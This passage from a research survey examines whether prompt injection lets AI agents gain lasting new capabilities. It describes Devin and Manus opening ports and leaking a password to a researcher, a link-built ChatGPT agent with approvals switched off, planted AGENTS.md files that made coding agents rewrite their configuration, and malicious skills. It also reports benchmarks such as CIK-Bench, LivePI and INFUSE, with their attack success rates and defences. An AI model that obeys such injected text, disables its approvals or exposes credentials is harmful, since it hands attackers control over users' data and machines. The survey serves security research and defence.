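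It is unclear whether Zenity's document would work today, partly because the models have improved. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* describes the best current models as substantially more resistant but does not consider the problem solved. The project recommends having a separate agent with few or no tools read untrusted material, including Gmail, and pass a summary to the main agent. An injection could still influence the summary, but the agent that reads the original text would have little power to act on it. The Dutch data protection authority told people and organisations not to run OpenClaw on systems that hold sensitive data.

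### Hosted agents that opened a port

OpenClaw usually runs on its owner's machine. Devin, a coding agent from Cognition, and Manus, a general-purpose agent from the start-up Butterfly Effect, run on machines that their vendors provide. In 2025, each had a tool that could make a port on its machine reachable from the internet. (A port is a numbered entry point through which a program accepts network connections.) The tool lets a user try out a website that Devin has built, for example.

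Johann Rehberger, who had also reported the Copilot, Amp and Kiro flaws, showed that injected text could make both agents use this tool for an attacker. In Embrace The Red's *AI Kill Chain in Action*, Devin visited a malicious website during its research. It then started a web server that shared the files on its machine, opened the server to the internet and leaked the address to Rehberger, who could browse the files. Devin refused at first, and the attack succeeded only after Rehberger reworked it. Cognition had used the tool's description to instruct the model not to expose a certain kind of program, but nothing outside the model enforced this.

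Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet* describes an attack in which Manus read a PDF to summarise it and followed an injection at the end. The agent's machine ran a password-protected version of the VS Code editor that works in a web browser. Manus exposed the editor to the internet, looked up the password and sent the address and password to Rehberger's server. Rehberger then logged in and had full control of the machine, including any code, documents and secrets on it.

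Neither agent installed anything or changed its permissions. Both were meant to have the port tool, so calling it was tool misuse. But the open port is a new channel, and it gives an attacker more than a single stolen file would. A person with the address can look around, take what seems valuable and come back, without fitting every request into one injection. In the Manus case, they can also run programs. How long the access lasts depends on how long the port and the machine stay up, which Rehberger's reports do not establish. The damage is more contained than in the OpenClaw attacks because an intruder gets into the agent's machine, not the user's own computer.

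Cursor's agent had a comparable weakness, which the security company Straiker discovered and named NomShub. SecurityWeek's *Cursor AI Vulnerability Exposed Developer Devices* reports that text in a malicious code repository could lead the agent to open the editor's own remote-access tunnel, though this also required a flaw in the sandbox. AppSec Adventures' *NomShub* (2026) says version 3.0 fixed the weakness.

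Rehberger reported the problem to Cognition on 6 April 2025. The company confirmed receipt a few days later but did not answer questions about a fix. Rehberger went public after more than 120 days, on 8 August according to Willison's chronology. Rehberger sent Manus its report on 1 June 2025, through the ordinary support address. The Manus team stayed in touch, but Rehberger could not tell whether it had committed to a specific fix. Both reports belong to Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025), a series that Rehberger intended partly to draw attention to unresponsive vendors.

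Little later evidence exists about either product. Adversa AI's *Devin Agent Security Risks*, an undated assessment by a security company, found no approval step for Devin's actions in its documented default settings. If that is right, Devin may still be able to open a port without approval.

Rehberger's suggested fixes would keep the feature. For Devin, the main one was a confirmation step outside the chat, where the model cannot influence it. For Manus, Rehberger also proposed limiting connections to approved network addresses. This limit seems especially well suited to the problem, because a user could still test a website from the office, while a stranger with the same link could not connect.

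### Granting access to an outside application

A browser agent could create a channel with a single click. Many services use OAuth, a standard that lets a person give an outside application access to an account without sharing the password. The person clicks to agree on a consent screen, and the application can then read the requested mail or files, often until someone withdraws the permission. An injection that got a browser agent to agree would be a simple example of capability acquisition without changing the agent's own configuration.

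No published report appears to document a browser agent doing this. The closest test comes from Varonis, a data security company. According to The Hacker News, Varonis built an OpenClaw agent called Pinchy, gave it a Gmail inbox full of invented business data and sent it four kinds of phishing message. One led to a malicious consent screen that posed as a timesheet application. Pinchy checked the address the screen would send it to next, judged it suspicious and stopped without granting access.

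The same agent did badly when a message simply asked for data. Although its instructions told it to verify senders first, it emailed mock cloud credentials to an outsider who posed as a team leader during an emergency, and it sent a list of 247 invented customers to someone who asked for the weekly export. Varonis concludes that such agents are better than many people at spotting suspicious web addresses but worse at noticing that a request is odd. A supposed colleague's request to approve a consent screen with an unremarkable address would therefore be a harder test than the one Pinchy passed.

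### The agent that came from a link

In July 2026, Zenity published AgentForger, an attack on ChatGPT's Workspace Agents. Employees build these agents by describing what they want in a conversation. The agents can use the employee's email, calendar and file storage, and can run on a schedule. In the attack, one click on a link created a complete new agent that worked for the attacker.

The instructions came from the link itself, not from anything ChatGPT had read. Zenity Labs explains that the address of the page for building agents could include a first message, which the page submitted as soon as it opened. If the employee was logged in and had already connected at least one service, the builder followed the instructions. In the demonstration, it connected the new agent to the employee's existing accounts, switched off approvals for Outlook, deployed the agent and scheduled it to run every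 five minutes. The agent then checked the inbox for emails from the researchers and carried out the tasks in them.

Zenity classifies AgentForger as cross-site request forgery, a web attack in which a link or page makes someone's browser send a request they never intended, and the website accepts it because they are logged in. Here the builder received the text as if the employee had typed it, so even a model that perfectly separated data from instructions would have followed it. AgentForger is therefore not a prompt injection case, although it gave an attacker more than most of those cases did.

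Zenity reported the problem to OpenAI on 4 June 2026. OpenAI accepted the report the next day and had fixed the problem by 8 June. According to Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026), the fix removed the part of the address that carried the message.

Zenity had named a second cause, which was that the builder let the same conversation create an agent and turn off that agent's approvals. Neither of its announcements mentions a change to this. An injection that reached the builder another way, such as in a document the employee asked it to consult, might still be able to turn off approvals, although Zenity did not report testing this.

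## Surveys of incidents and deployed systems

By early December 2026, no published report had confirmed a criminal attack in which injected text gave an agent a new capability. In the nearest case, in October 2026, a security company stopped a customer's coding agent that was following instructions in a planted file. Criminals have spread malicious extensions for agents on a large scale, but mostly by getting people to install them.

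### Thirty-six attacks, stage by stage

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) collects thirty-six attacks on products built around language models, dating from February 2023 to January 2026. It describes the attacks as prominent but doesn't explain how they were found or what was left out. Most are demonstrations by researchers, including CurXecute, the Copilot flaw and Devin's open port. One of the few real losses came in November 2024, when someone messaged Freysa, an agent in charge of a cryptocurrency wallet, and persuaded it to hand over $47,000. That attack was made directly, in messages to the agent, and gave it no new capability. The collection is therefore a good guide to what attackers could do, but not to how often they do it.

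A kill chain is a list of the steps in an attack. Brodt and colleagues used one with seven stages and recorded which stages each attack included and how it carried them out. None of the stages is defined as gaining a capability, though several overlap with it.

| Stage | Meaning in the survey | Is it capability acquisition? |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Injected text reaches the model | No |
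| Privilege escalation | The model does something it was trained or told to refuse | Only if a lasting check is loosened |
| Reconnaissance | The injected text makes the model look for useful files and tools | No |
| Persistence | The instructions survive in memory or in data the model will read again | Sometimes |
| Command and control | The attacker can keep sending new instructions | Yes |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, users or programs | Sometimes |
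| Action on objective | The attacker steals data, runs code or does other harm | No |

Persistence and command and control are the closest matches, although persistence also covers planted preferences that add no capability.

Brodt and colleagues didn't always code individual attacks along these lines. They put CurXecute in the category for poisoned long-term memory, although the attack changed a list of MCP servers. They coded Devin's open port as lateral movement, with no persistence and no command channel, although it let a stranger browse the files on the agent's machine. Adding up one column of their table therefore doesn't give a count of capability acquisitions.

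The attacks get longer over time. None of the 3 from 2023 had more than three stages, while 7 of the 12 from 2024 and 15 of the 21 since then had four or more. The total of 22 matches the stages listed for each attack. The paper's abstract gives at least 21 and its introduction at least 15, which probably covers only the latest period. Some of the growth may come from the choice of cases, since researchers who already know that injection works have more reason to publish a long attack than a short one.

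Only two of the thirty-six had a command channel that ran through the model itself. In October 2024, Johann Rehberger planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory that made it repeatedly fetch new commands from a page on GitHub. In January 2026, Varonis published Reprompt, an attack in which Microsoft Copilot kept fetching new prompts from an attacker's server throughout a session. Much like AgentForger, Reprompt began with a link that carried the first prompt.

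The number is low partly because of the definition. In several other attacks, the injection made the agent run a program, and the attacker then controlled the computer through ordinary malware. Brodt and colleagues exclude these because the attacker used the model only to get in. An attacker who can already run programs has little need to send orders through a model that might refuse them. The survey also ends in January 2026, a month before HiddenLayer's attack on OpenClaw, which would have counted.

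### How MITRE classifies these changes

On 9 February 2026, MITRE (2026) published an investigation of four OpenClaw incidents from the previous two weeks. MITRE's catalogue sorts attack techniques by tactic, meaning the attacker's goal. The investigation lists changes to an agent's configuration under defence evasion, because injected text can switch off the agent's security features. This category fits the Copilot case, in which the agent turned off its approvals, but it fits Zenity's chat account less well, because that change added a person the agent would obey and didn't alter its security features.

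The investigation's table of techniques has no separate row for new command channels. MITRE describes HiddenLayer's attack as command and control through prompt injection, but the table puts the attack's lasting part under persistence, as poisoned memory or context. Someone using the table to record a similar attack would have to split it between several entries.

MITRE also rates how mature each technique is. It rates configuration changes as "demonstrated" and supply-chain attacks through third-party skills as "realized", its term for techniques that have appeared in real attacks. Countermeasures for configuration changes are listed only as still under investigation.

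Only one of the four incidents, HiddenLayer's attack, involved an injection that led the agent to make a lasting change to its set-up. In another, a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages open to the internet. Others published a poisoned skill as a proof of concept, and it was downloaded more than 4,000 times within an hour, helped by marketplace flaws that made it look trustworthy. In the remaining case, a malicious link changed OpenClaw's configuration through a forged web request, with no injected text.

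### Extensions that people installed

Criminals use agents' extensions to spread malware. In the ClawHavoc campaign of February 2026, at least 1,184 skills stole login credentials from people who installed them. Li, Wu and colleagues report a campaign in July 2026 that reached more than 1.7 million installations before it was disrupted. It collected cloud credentials and other keys from developers' computers and from the servers that build and test their software.

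An attacker can publish such a skill easily because the major marketplaces require no security review. ChatGPT plugins, an earlier kind of extension that OpenAI withdrew in 2024, had to pass automated and human checks. Their code ran on the provider's servers, whereas skills can run scripts on the user's machine with the user's privileges. Li, Wu and colleagues also cite a scan of 42,447 skills that found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of them, though the developers of vulnerable skills may have been careless rather than malicious.

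*A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) reports that a tampered copy of the Claude Code extension was available in Cursor's marketplace for about 11 hours on 29 October 2026. Windows and macOS users who installed or updated the extension there during that time could have received it.

In all these campaigns, the agent or editor gained capabilities that served the attacker, but the attackers usually deceived a person into installing the extension. Agents that search marketplaces by themselves may have made some of the installations, and the published totals don't separate those from installations by people. Still, ClawHavoc is much better evidence that malicious extensions are profitable than that injected agents install them.

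### Injections on the public web

Researchers have also found many injections on live websites. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covers reports that Google and the security company Forcepoint published in the same week of April 2026. Google searched a collection of two to three billion crawled pages a month, concentrating on static sites such as blogs and forums and leaving out social media. Such a search also can't cover private email, workplace chat or shared documents, which carried the injections in several of the OpenClaw and Cursor demonstrations.

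The known aims of these web injections are mostly short-term. OffSeq's *Web-Based Indirect Prompt Injection Observed in the Wild* summarises research that found 22 ways of hiding injected text, and attempts to get past AI systems that review advertisements, to manipulate search results and to destroy data. Mascellino's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency. An agent that obeyed would be misusing a payment tool it already had. Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that criminals were developing tools for indirect injection by August.

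Finding malicious text on a page also doesn't show that any agent obeyed it. These searches measure attempted attacks, so they count a page that no agent ever visits the same as one whose injection has worked.

### The file in the Downloads folder

The October 2026 case comes closer because an agent did obey. According to Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, the company's software stopped a customer's coding agent as it tried to install a malicious package. The agent was following an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder. Developers normally put a file with this name in a project to tell coding agents how to work there, so agents treat its contents as instructions. This one looked like ordinary engineering notes, and nobody knew how it had got into the folder.

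Forever Security used isolated machines to test a malicious file written for OpenAI's Codex, which told the agent to rewrite its own configuration. *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Codex first changed its settings and then installed a package, and that the attack worked in more than 90% of attempts. The new settings applied to the whole computer, so every later Codex session would run the attacker's command, whatever project the user opened. Most of the tests used a harmless substitute for the malicious package, and Forever Security ran the real one once.

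The live incident is less certain than the tests. Forever Security says it stopped the customer's agent before any malicious code ran, but it is unclear whether the agent had already saved the change to its settings. The incident is a confirmed attempt, and it would be a capability acquisition in the wild if the agent had saved the change.

How the file arrived is also unknown. Forever Security built a web page that saved such a file to the Downloads folder without asking, which shows that a website could have delivered it. A person or another program could also have put it there. Codex follows these files only in folders the user has marked as trusted, but Downloads counts as trusted once the user has worked there.

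The researchers then wrote their own file for Claude Code, which they found much harder to fool. In about half of their attempts, Claude Code changed its settings to send its traffic, including the token that keeps the user logged in, through a server they controlled. Claude Code normally asks a person before making such a change. This result comes only from the laboratory and is not evidence of what criminals have done.

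Forever Security goes too far in arguing that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, on the grounds that an agent that obeys its instruction file is working as designed. A harness could refuse to load instructions from Downloads, or ask the user about a file it hasn't seen before, and still support instruction files elsewhere. The company also sells monitoring for agents, so it has a commercial interest in the problem being one that vendors can't fix. Its finding that about half of its customers run a coding agent in Downloads may not hold for other companies. David (2026), in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, gives the more practical advice never to start an agent in that folder and to treat instruction files like code.

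### What configuration files reveal

Any unnoticed attacks might have left traces in agents' settings. In *Scanning the Harness*, Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) examined such settings in 3,171 public GitHub repositories in September 2026. They looked for risky configurations rather than attacks, but their study is the best available picture of what people's coding agents are set up to do.

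The researchers found 9,295 candidates through GitHub topics, curated lists and plugin marketplaces, and removed those with few or no agent components. This left 2,660 working set-ups with at least two kinds of component, and 511 collections of skills. A scanner checked the files against fixed rules, and a second program rechecked most of the results. A language model then judged doubtful cases, and one researcher reviewed the findings by hand.

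Of the 2,660 set-ups, 409 (15.4%) had at least one of three security exposures:

| Exposure | Set-ups | Share of all set-ups |
|---|---|---|
| An MCP server listed without a fixed version | 260 | 9.8% |
| A skill that pre-approves broad use of tools | 101 | 3.8% |
| A standing permission to run broad kinds of command | 67 | 2.5% |

Of the 1,063 set-ups with any MCP configuration, 24.5% had an unpinned server version. The harness may run different code after an update even though the settings file stays the same. If an attacker takes over the server's package, the agent can gain a malicious tool without reading any injected text or editing anything. Broad permissions to run commands matter more for injection than unpinned versions do, since an agent that has them may be able to install software or change its settings without asking. Pre-approvals in skills don't last as long, at least in Claude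 Code, which cancels them when the user sends the next message.

The researcher's own judgements matched the recorded labels in 93.3% of cases, but in only 70.7% of those that had needed the language model. The disputed cases make little difference to the totals, but an error shared by both programs mattered more. Both had treated a certain kind of permission in Claude Code as allowing any command, contrary to the product's documentation, so agreement between them did not expose the error. Kapner and colleagues removed 62 findings because of it.

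Kapner and colleagues didn't run any agents, so they didn't test whether the settings in a file took effect. A file can list a server that the harness never starts, or grant a permission that a stricter company policy overrides. They also didn't measure how many exposures their scanner missed, and they warn that their sample favours repositories that advertise their agent tools. Private company set-ups may be quite different.

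The biggest gap for capability acquisition is that they didn't study who added each setting, which may not be clear from the file alone. Many of the relevant files are also missing from public repositories. Amp's settings and the MCP list that Kiro rewrote in February 2026 were in the user's personal folders, where a scan of GitHub would not find them.

### Why logs could hide an attack

Logs also may not show whether a prompt injection caused a change. A harness may record when the agent saved a settings file, but if the agent had permission to do so, the entry can look the same whether the agent was following the user's request or instructions on a web page. To tell these apart, an investigator would need to know what the model had read just before the save. The web page may have changed since then, and the user may have deleted the conversation.

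Li, Cui and colleagues found that an attacker can influence an agent's later sessions through the agent's own files, including its configuration. The log of a session in which the agent leaks data may then contain no suspicious text.

Forever Security's software flagged the package only because other researchers had already identified it as malicious. The campaign behind the package had gone unnoticed for about two years before that. The same check would have missed an unknown package, or a change that opened a channel without installing anything.

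Such attacks may also be rare. Criminals who can get hundreds of thousands of people to install a malicious skill have little reason to try injecting instructions that a model will often refuse. The published evidence can't distinguish between these two explanations. Many companies that host agents have both the conversations and the history of settings changes, so they could begin to distinguish them by checking how often a change followed something the agent had read rather than a request from its user.

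## Injection benchmarks and what they count

A controlled test could measure how often injected text gives an agent a new capability, which incident reports and logs cannot show. Researchers have built many benchmarks in which they plant instructions where an agent will read them and record what it does next. Most count harm the agent does with tools it already has. When a test involves a malicious skill, the researchers usually installed it beforehand, so the results do not show whether injected text could have made the agent install it.

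### A task, a planted instruction and a success test

In each test case, the user gives the agent an ordinary task, such as summarising an inbox, and the attacker places an instruction in something the agent will read during that task. A success test then checks whether the agent did what the attacker wanted. The public contest behind *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) used 41 scenarios of this kind. In one, the attacker wants the agent to mark an email about a deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

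Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026), in *LivePI*, write the success test as a formula. For each case i,

Successᵢ = Aᵢ × Mᵢ

For each case i, Aᵢ is 1 if the planted text affected what the agent did, and Mᵢ is 1 if the attacker's goal was achieved. Each is 0 otherwise. An attack counts as successful only if both are 1, so a file that the agent deletes by mistake does not count. The attack success rate is the share of cases with a successful attack.

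This formula could measure capability acquisition. If the attacker's goal is to add an entry to the agent's list of MCP servers, then M is 1 when the entry is there, and the success rate is the rate of acquisition. A benchmark measures this only if its designers choose such a goal and build an environment in which the agent's setup can change.

### Fixed tool lists

InjecAgent and AgentDojo are early benchmarks from 2024. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains that InjecAgent places injections in tool output and tests a single simulated tool call. AgentDojo's environment keeps track of changes, and its designers supplied a set of tools for applications such as email, banking, calendars and shopping.

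A benchmark with a fixed list of tools cannot record an agent gaining a new one. If the harness offers the same tools in every round, an agent that asks for any other tool gets an error. If calls are also simulated, an "install extension" tool could report success without giving the agent anything new to use in the next round.

A benchmark with a fixed tool list rules out new tools, but it could still record new channels or loosened checks. Suppose one of the tools adds people to the list of accounts that may command the agent. If the environment tracks changes, the success test can check whether a stranger was added. The agent would have gained a channel through a tool it already had, as Devin and Manus did when they opened ports.

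Benchmarks that give the agent a shell are harder to judge by their tool lists. In INFUSE, the agent's only tool runs one shell command per turn. The tool list never grows, but the agent can use the shell to install software, create accounts and edit settings. INFUSE records an acquisition only if its success tests check for it.

The public contest gave the attacker and the agent one turn each, and the attacker knew the target action in advance, sometimes down to the exact tool call. This format can't capture an injection that changes a setting today and causes damage next week.

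### CIK-Bench

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) studied that kind of delay in *Your Agent, Their Asset*. Their benchmark, CIK-Bench, which appeared in April 2026, tests what an OpenClaw agent does after an attacker has tampered with the files the agent keeps between sessions. The agent ran on a Mac Mini with access to local files, a real Gmail account and the payment service Stripe in test mode.

The name stands for the three kinds of stored material that the researchers poisoned. Capability means the agent's skills, identity means the files that describe its character, its rules and its owner, and knowledge means its long-term memory. (Some of the knowledge attacks planted a false statement earlier in the same conversation, without changing a file.)

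Wang and colleagues tested for 12 harmful outcomes. Half are leaks, for example of API keys, customer records or a passport scan. The rest are actions that are hard to undo, such as issuing refunds or deleting the agent's own workspace. The test has 88 cases: 12 with no poisoning, 24 with poisoned knowledge, 26 with poisoned identity and 26 with poisoned capability. They ran each case five times on each of four models, for a total of 1,760 runs.

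Most attacks take two sessions. In one example, the agent records in its memory that its owner regularly issues a batch of refunds. In a later session, when asked for the usual refunds, it pays customers back without checking. The researchers confirmed the outcomes using delivered emails, Stripe's records and the file system. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent acted without asking for confirmation.

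| Poisoned material | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 25.0% | 36.7% | 26.7% | 24.6% |
| Knowledge | 44.2% | 80.8% | 83.3% | 89.2% | 74.4% |
| Identity | 33.1% | 63.1% | 75.4% | 85.4% | 64.3% |
| Capability | 55.4% | 57.7% | 71.5% | 88.5% | 68.3% |

### Planting a capability and inducing its acquisition

Wang and colleagues also report how often the poisoned material got into the agent. For capability, the rate is 100% for every model because a user installs the malicious skill as part of the test. The researchers count this installation as the injection, so no model had a chance to refuse.

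The capability figures therefore measure how often harm follows once a malicious skill is in place. They are good evidence about the danger of the ClawHavoc skills, but none of them, including the 100%, measures how often an email or a web page could make an agent install such a skill.

In the identity and long-term memory tests, the agent could accept or refuse the change. The researchers prompted it to change its own files and compared the workspace before and after. Opus 4.6 made the requested change to its memory file in 75.0% of runs, and the other models did so in at least 98.3%. For identity files, acceptance rates ranged from 65.4% for Opus 4.6 to 96.2% for GPT-5.4.

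Some of the identity attacks may come closer to capability acquisition than the attacks labelled "capability". In one, the agent added the attacker's web address to its owner's profile as a backup location, and later uploaded credentials there. Because of text it had read, the agent had arguably created a lasting channel for sending data to a stranger. However, the test program delivered its prompts through Telegram, which is also how an owner typically talks to OpenClaw. If the prompts that planted the address arrived that way, as seems likely, the agent had good reason to treat them as its owner's wishes. The same text in a web page might have had much less success.

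The capability results also combine two different attacks. In 12 of the 26 cases, the malicious instruction was in the skill's text, which the model reads. In the other 14, it was in a script, which the model usually runs without reading.

| Model | Malicious text in the skill | Malicious script in the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.0% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.0% | 98.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0% | 77.1% |
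| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.3% | 100% |

Capability attacks had similar overall success rates against Opus 4.6 (55.4%) and GPT-5.4 (57.7%), but for different reasons. Opus 4.6 ignored almost all the malicious text but ran every script. GPT-5.4 followed the text more often but sometimes read a script first and refused to run it. Wang and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in the agent's architecture rather than in particular models. The script results support this, and they fit the BrokenClaw attack, in which the agent copied a plugin without inspecting it. The text results support it less well, since the success rate varied from 3.3% to 75.0% depending on the model.

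With Opus 4.6, a hidden script was almost certain to run once the skill was installed and the user asked for it. The most important unknown in the attack is therefore whether injected text could get the skill installed, which CIK-Bench was not designed to measure.

### Why the stages do not multiply

Multiplying the success rates of an attack's stages can give the wrong success rate for the whole attack. In CIK-Bench's identity poisoning tests, Opus 4.6 accepted the planted content in 65.4% of runs. Once the content was in place, it triggered the harmful action in 60.8%. Multiplying these rates gives 39.8%, but when the researchers ran both stages in sequence, only 33.1% of attacks succeeded.

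The two stage rates come from different experiments. To measure triggering, the researchers themselves wrote all the poisoned content into the files, including content the agent would normally have refused. In the full attack, only content the agent accepts can trigger anything, and the accepted cases may be the less dangerous ones.

Two invented cases make this clearer. An agent always accepts a mild change, which later causes harm 20% of the time. It accepts a blatant change only 20% of the time, but that change always causes harm. The average acceptance rate is 60%, and so is the average trigger rate, which suggests that 36% of attacks will succeed. In fact each case succeeds 20% of the time, so the true rate is 20%. In general, if aᵢ is the chance of acceptance in case i and tᵢ is the chance of triggering,

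mean(aᵢtᵢ) = mean(aᵢ) × mean(tᵢ) + cov(aᵢ, tᵢ)

The covariance is negative when the changes an agent readily accepts are the ones that rarely lead to harm. Multiplying the averages is correct only if the covariance is zero.

Even this formula assumes that planted content works equally well whoever writes it. An agent may record a false fact in weaker words than the attacker's, or add a warning, while the researchers' preloaded version had neither change. Chance may also contribute to the error, since the 33.1% has a standard deviation of 3.1 points across the five runs. The same calculation overestimates the rate for GPT-5.4 (73.3% predicted, 63.1% measured) and slightly underestimates it for Sonnet 4.5 (83.0% predicted, 85.4% measured).

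For the same reason, multiplying an installation rate from one study by CIK-Bench's capability results would not give the missing number. To measure it, researchers would have to run both stages in sequence on the same agent.

### What the defences blocked

Wang and colleagues tested three defences on Sonnet 4.5, the model with the highest attack success rates. One added safety facts to the agent's memory, another added safety principles to its rules, and the third added a security skill called GuardianClaw, which gives the agent a checklist to go through before any consequential action.

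| Defence | No poisoning | Knowledge | Identity | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 89.2% | 85.4% | 88.5% |
| Safety facts in memory | 8.3% | 35.8% | 36.2% | 76.9% |
| Principles in the rules | 13.3% | 55.0% | 49.2% | 75.4% |
| GuardianClaw | 1.7% | 17.5% | 9.2% | 63.8% |

GuardianClaw worked best, but 63.8% of capability attacks still succeeded. A checklist can only influence the model's decisions, and a script does its damage without another decision by the model. Scripts account for 14 of the 26 capability cases, so a defence that stopped every malicious text but no scripts would still let 53.8% of capability attacks succeed. GuardianClaw also had to be loaded at the start of each session. When the researchers only installed it, the agent did not use it, and 83.1% of capability attacks succeeded.

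In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues tried to protect the agent's memory and identity files by telling it to show its owner any lasting change to them and wait for approval. Across the four models, the share of malicious changes the agent made fell from 87.0% to 5.0%. But the share of legitimate changes it made, such as noting a new contact, fell from 100% to between 0.5% and 13.2%, depending on the model. The researchers see this as a basic trade-off between safety and an agent's ability to learn, because the agent could not tell good changes from bad ones.

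The trade-off is real, but these figures probably overstate its downside. The rule told the agent to ask before writing, and the experiment counted whether it had written, so an update still waiting for approval would count as blocked. An owner who is there to answer may face only one more question, but an agent working unattended could well lose the update. The rule also relied on the model to follow it, with no enforcement in the harness, and did not cover skills.

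### LivePI

Zhao and colleagues also tested a live OpenClaw agent, running it on a rented server with each of five models. Their benchmark has 169 cases, which differ in where the attacker's text appears, how it is worded and what the attacker wants. The overall attack success rate ranged from 10.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Location of the text | Cases | GPT-5.3-Codex | Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kimi K2.5 | GLM-5 |
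|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email | 50 | 20% | 2% | 12% | 6% | 6% |
| Local file | 50 | 34% | 0% | 30% | 12% | 50% |
| Code repository | 4 | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Web tutorial | 50 | 0% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| All | 169 | 27.2% | 10.7% | 29.6% | 16.6% | 27.8% |

The totals depend heavily on the mix of cases. Of the 18 successful attacks on Opus 4.6, 15 came through group chats and 2 through code repositories. The 150 cases that best fit the usual idea of indirect prompt injection place the text in an email, a file or a web tutorial. Only one of these attacks succeeded against Opus 4.6, compared with 20.7% against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

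Two of LivePI's five goals come close to capability acquisition: switching off the server's firewall and automatic security updates, and downloading and running an untrusted script. The researchers checked the firewall's actual state afterwards, as a test of acquisition should. They do not report success rates for each goal, but they tried all five once in group chats on each of three services, and every attempt succeeded on every model, including those to disable the firewall and run the script.

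The cause was that OpenClaw passed messages from any group member to the model in the same role as the owner's messages, whereas it labelled the contents of emails and files as tool output. The attacker could therefore give orders directly, without hiding them in an email or file. An attacker in the group already has much of the access that Zenity gained by using a document to add a chat account. LivePI shows how much an attacker can do with that access, but it doesn't show an injection creating it.

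The repository cases also begin after the decision to install has been made. The user asks the agent to set up a project, and the project's code carries out the attack when it runs. Installing the package was part of the task, so a successful attack does not show that the agent installed anything because of injected text.

Zhao and colleagues also tested a defence that screens text before the model reads it and then applies fixed rules to each tool call. With GPT-5.3-Codex, it stopped every attack in the benchmark by blocking the call or referring it to a person. In ordinary work it interrupted only 9 of 899 tool calls. This result can't be compared directly with the apparently much greater disruption from CIK-Bench's file protection, because the two experiments measured different things. Zhao and colleagues counted interruptions across a broad range of everyday tasks, many of which used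 tools that their special rules did not cover, while Wang and colleagues tested only requests to change protected files. Zhao and colleagues' defence also had rules written for the attack goals in LivePI, including one for firewall settings, and they say it should not be taken as general protection.

### INFUSE

INFUSE covers more of the relevant goals than the other benchmarks with published results. Nguyen and colleagues combined 40 tasks, mostly in software development and administration, with 56 attacks, and tested 19 models in isolated containers. Across 26,220 runs without a defence, the average attack success rate was 19.6% when a language model judged the records and 15.4% when a program checked for concrete traces of the attack. Success rates for individual models, as judged by the language model, ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%. The lowest figure, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, comes from runs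 that a cost limit cut short.

Several of the attacks would leave a lasting change. Such a change counts as capability acquisition only if it affects the agent, not just the project the agent is working on.

| Goal of the attack | Capability acquisition? |
|---|---|
| Add the attacker's access key to the project | Yes, if it lets the attacker into the agent's machine |
| Schedule a job that keeps running the attacker's remote script | Yes, a lasting channel into the machine |
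| Install a malicious package | Yes, if the agent can go on using it |
| Add the attacker's server as a source of packages | Yes, it widens where the agent's software comes from |
| Promote a service account to administrator | Only if the agent uses that account |
| Add a superuser to an application's starting data | No, it changes the application |
| Disable a project's checks on new code | No, unless those checks constrain the agent |

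Nguyen and colleagues report results by model, task and broad category of harm, but not by individual attack. These categories don't separate acquisition from other damage. "Privilege escalation", for instance, includes both the access key and a change that lets every user of a machine edit the project's files. They have released each run's records, labelled by attack, so someone could calculate a rate for each row of the table above.

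A set of 20 attacks used for further experiments provides a partial answer. It includes the attacks involving the access key, the superuser and the package source, but not data theft. Attacks in this set succeeded against GPT-5.4 15.0% of the time, compared with 12.6% for all attacks. The figures for GPT-4o mini were 46.5% and 33.8%. Attacks that change accounts and settings therefore seem no less likely to succeed than others. But the comparison is rough, because the set also contains minor sabotage, such as lowering a version number, and the mix of tasks may differ.

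The judge counts an agent as compromised if it adopts the attacker's goal, even if it never achieves it. That is reasonable for measuring whether a model is susceptible to injection, but an agent that tries and fails to add an access key has gained nothing. A program that checks the final state measures acquisition better, provided it doesn't mistake an ordinary action for the attacker's. The two methods disagreed in 10.8% of runs, mostly because the judge reported a compromise where the program found none.

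The harness also made a large difference to whether attacks worked. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 attacks that had worked in their simple harness and repeated them in Claude Code and Codex with the same models. Only 102 (22.4%) worked again. Success rates could differ especially widely for attacks that change an agent's own set-up, because commercial harnesses often have special rules for those files, while the simple harness has just a shell.

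### Tests that start with the skill installed

Other recent benchmarks test skills in more depth, but they also start with the skill already installed. *Skill-Inject* (2026) has 202 pairs of tasks and injections, built from 23 skills. In each pair, the attacker has added a line of text, and sometimes a script, to a skill that the agent loads. The benchmark measures whether the agent then does something harmful, much like the capability cases in CIK-Bench.

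Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Runaway Reaction*, tested pairs of skills that could do harm together, although nearly all the skills passed security checks individually. The outcomes they looked for included a hijacked agent configuration and a persistent backdoor. With unmodified skills and a prompt that helped the agent connect them, these occurred in 32.9% and 31.4% of trials on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With a prompt that described only a harmless task, the rates fell to 21.4% and 15.7%. The test comes close to measuring harmful changes to an agent's own set-up, but the attacker chose the skills and supplied the prompt, so it does not show what text in a web page or an email could do to an agent that someone else had set up.

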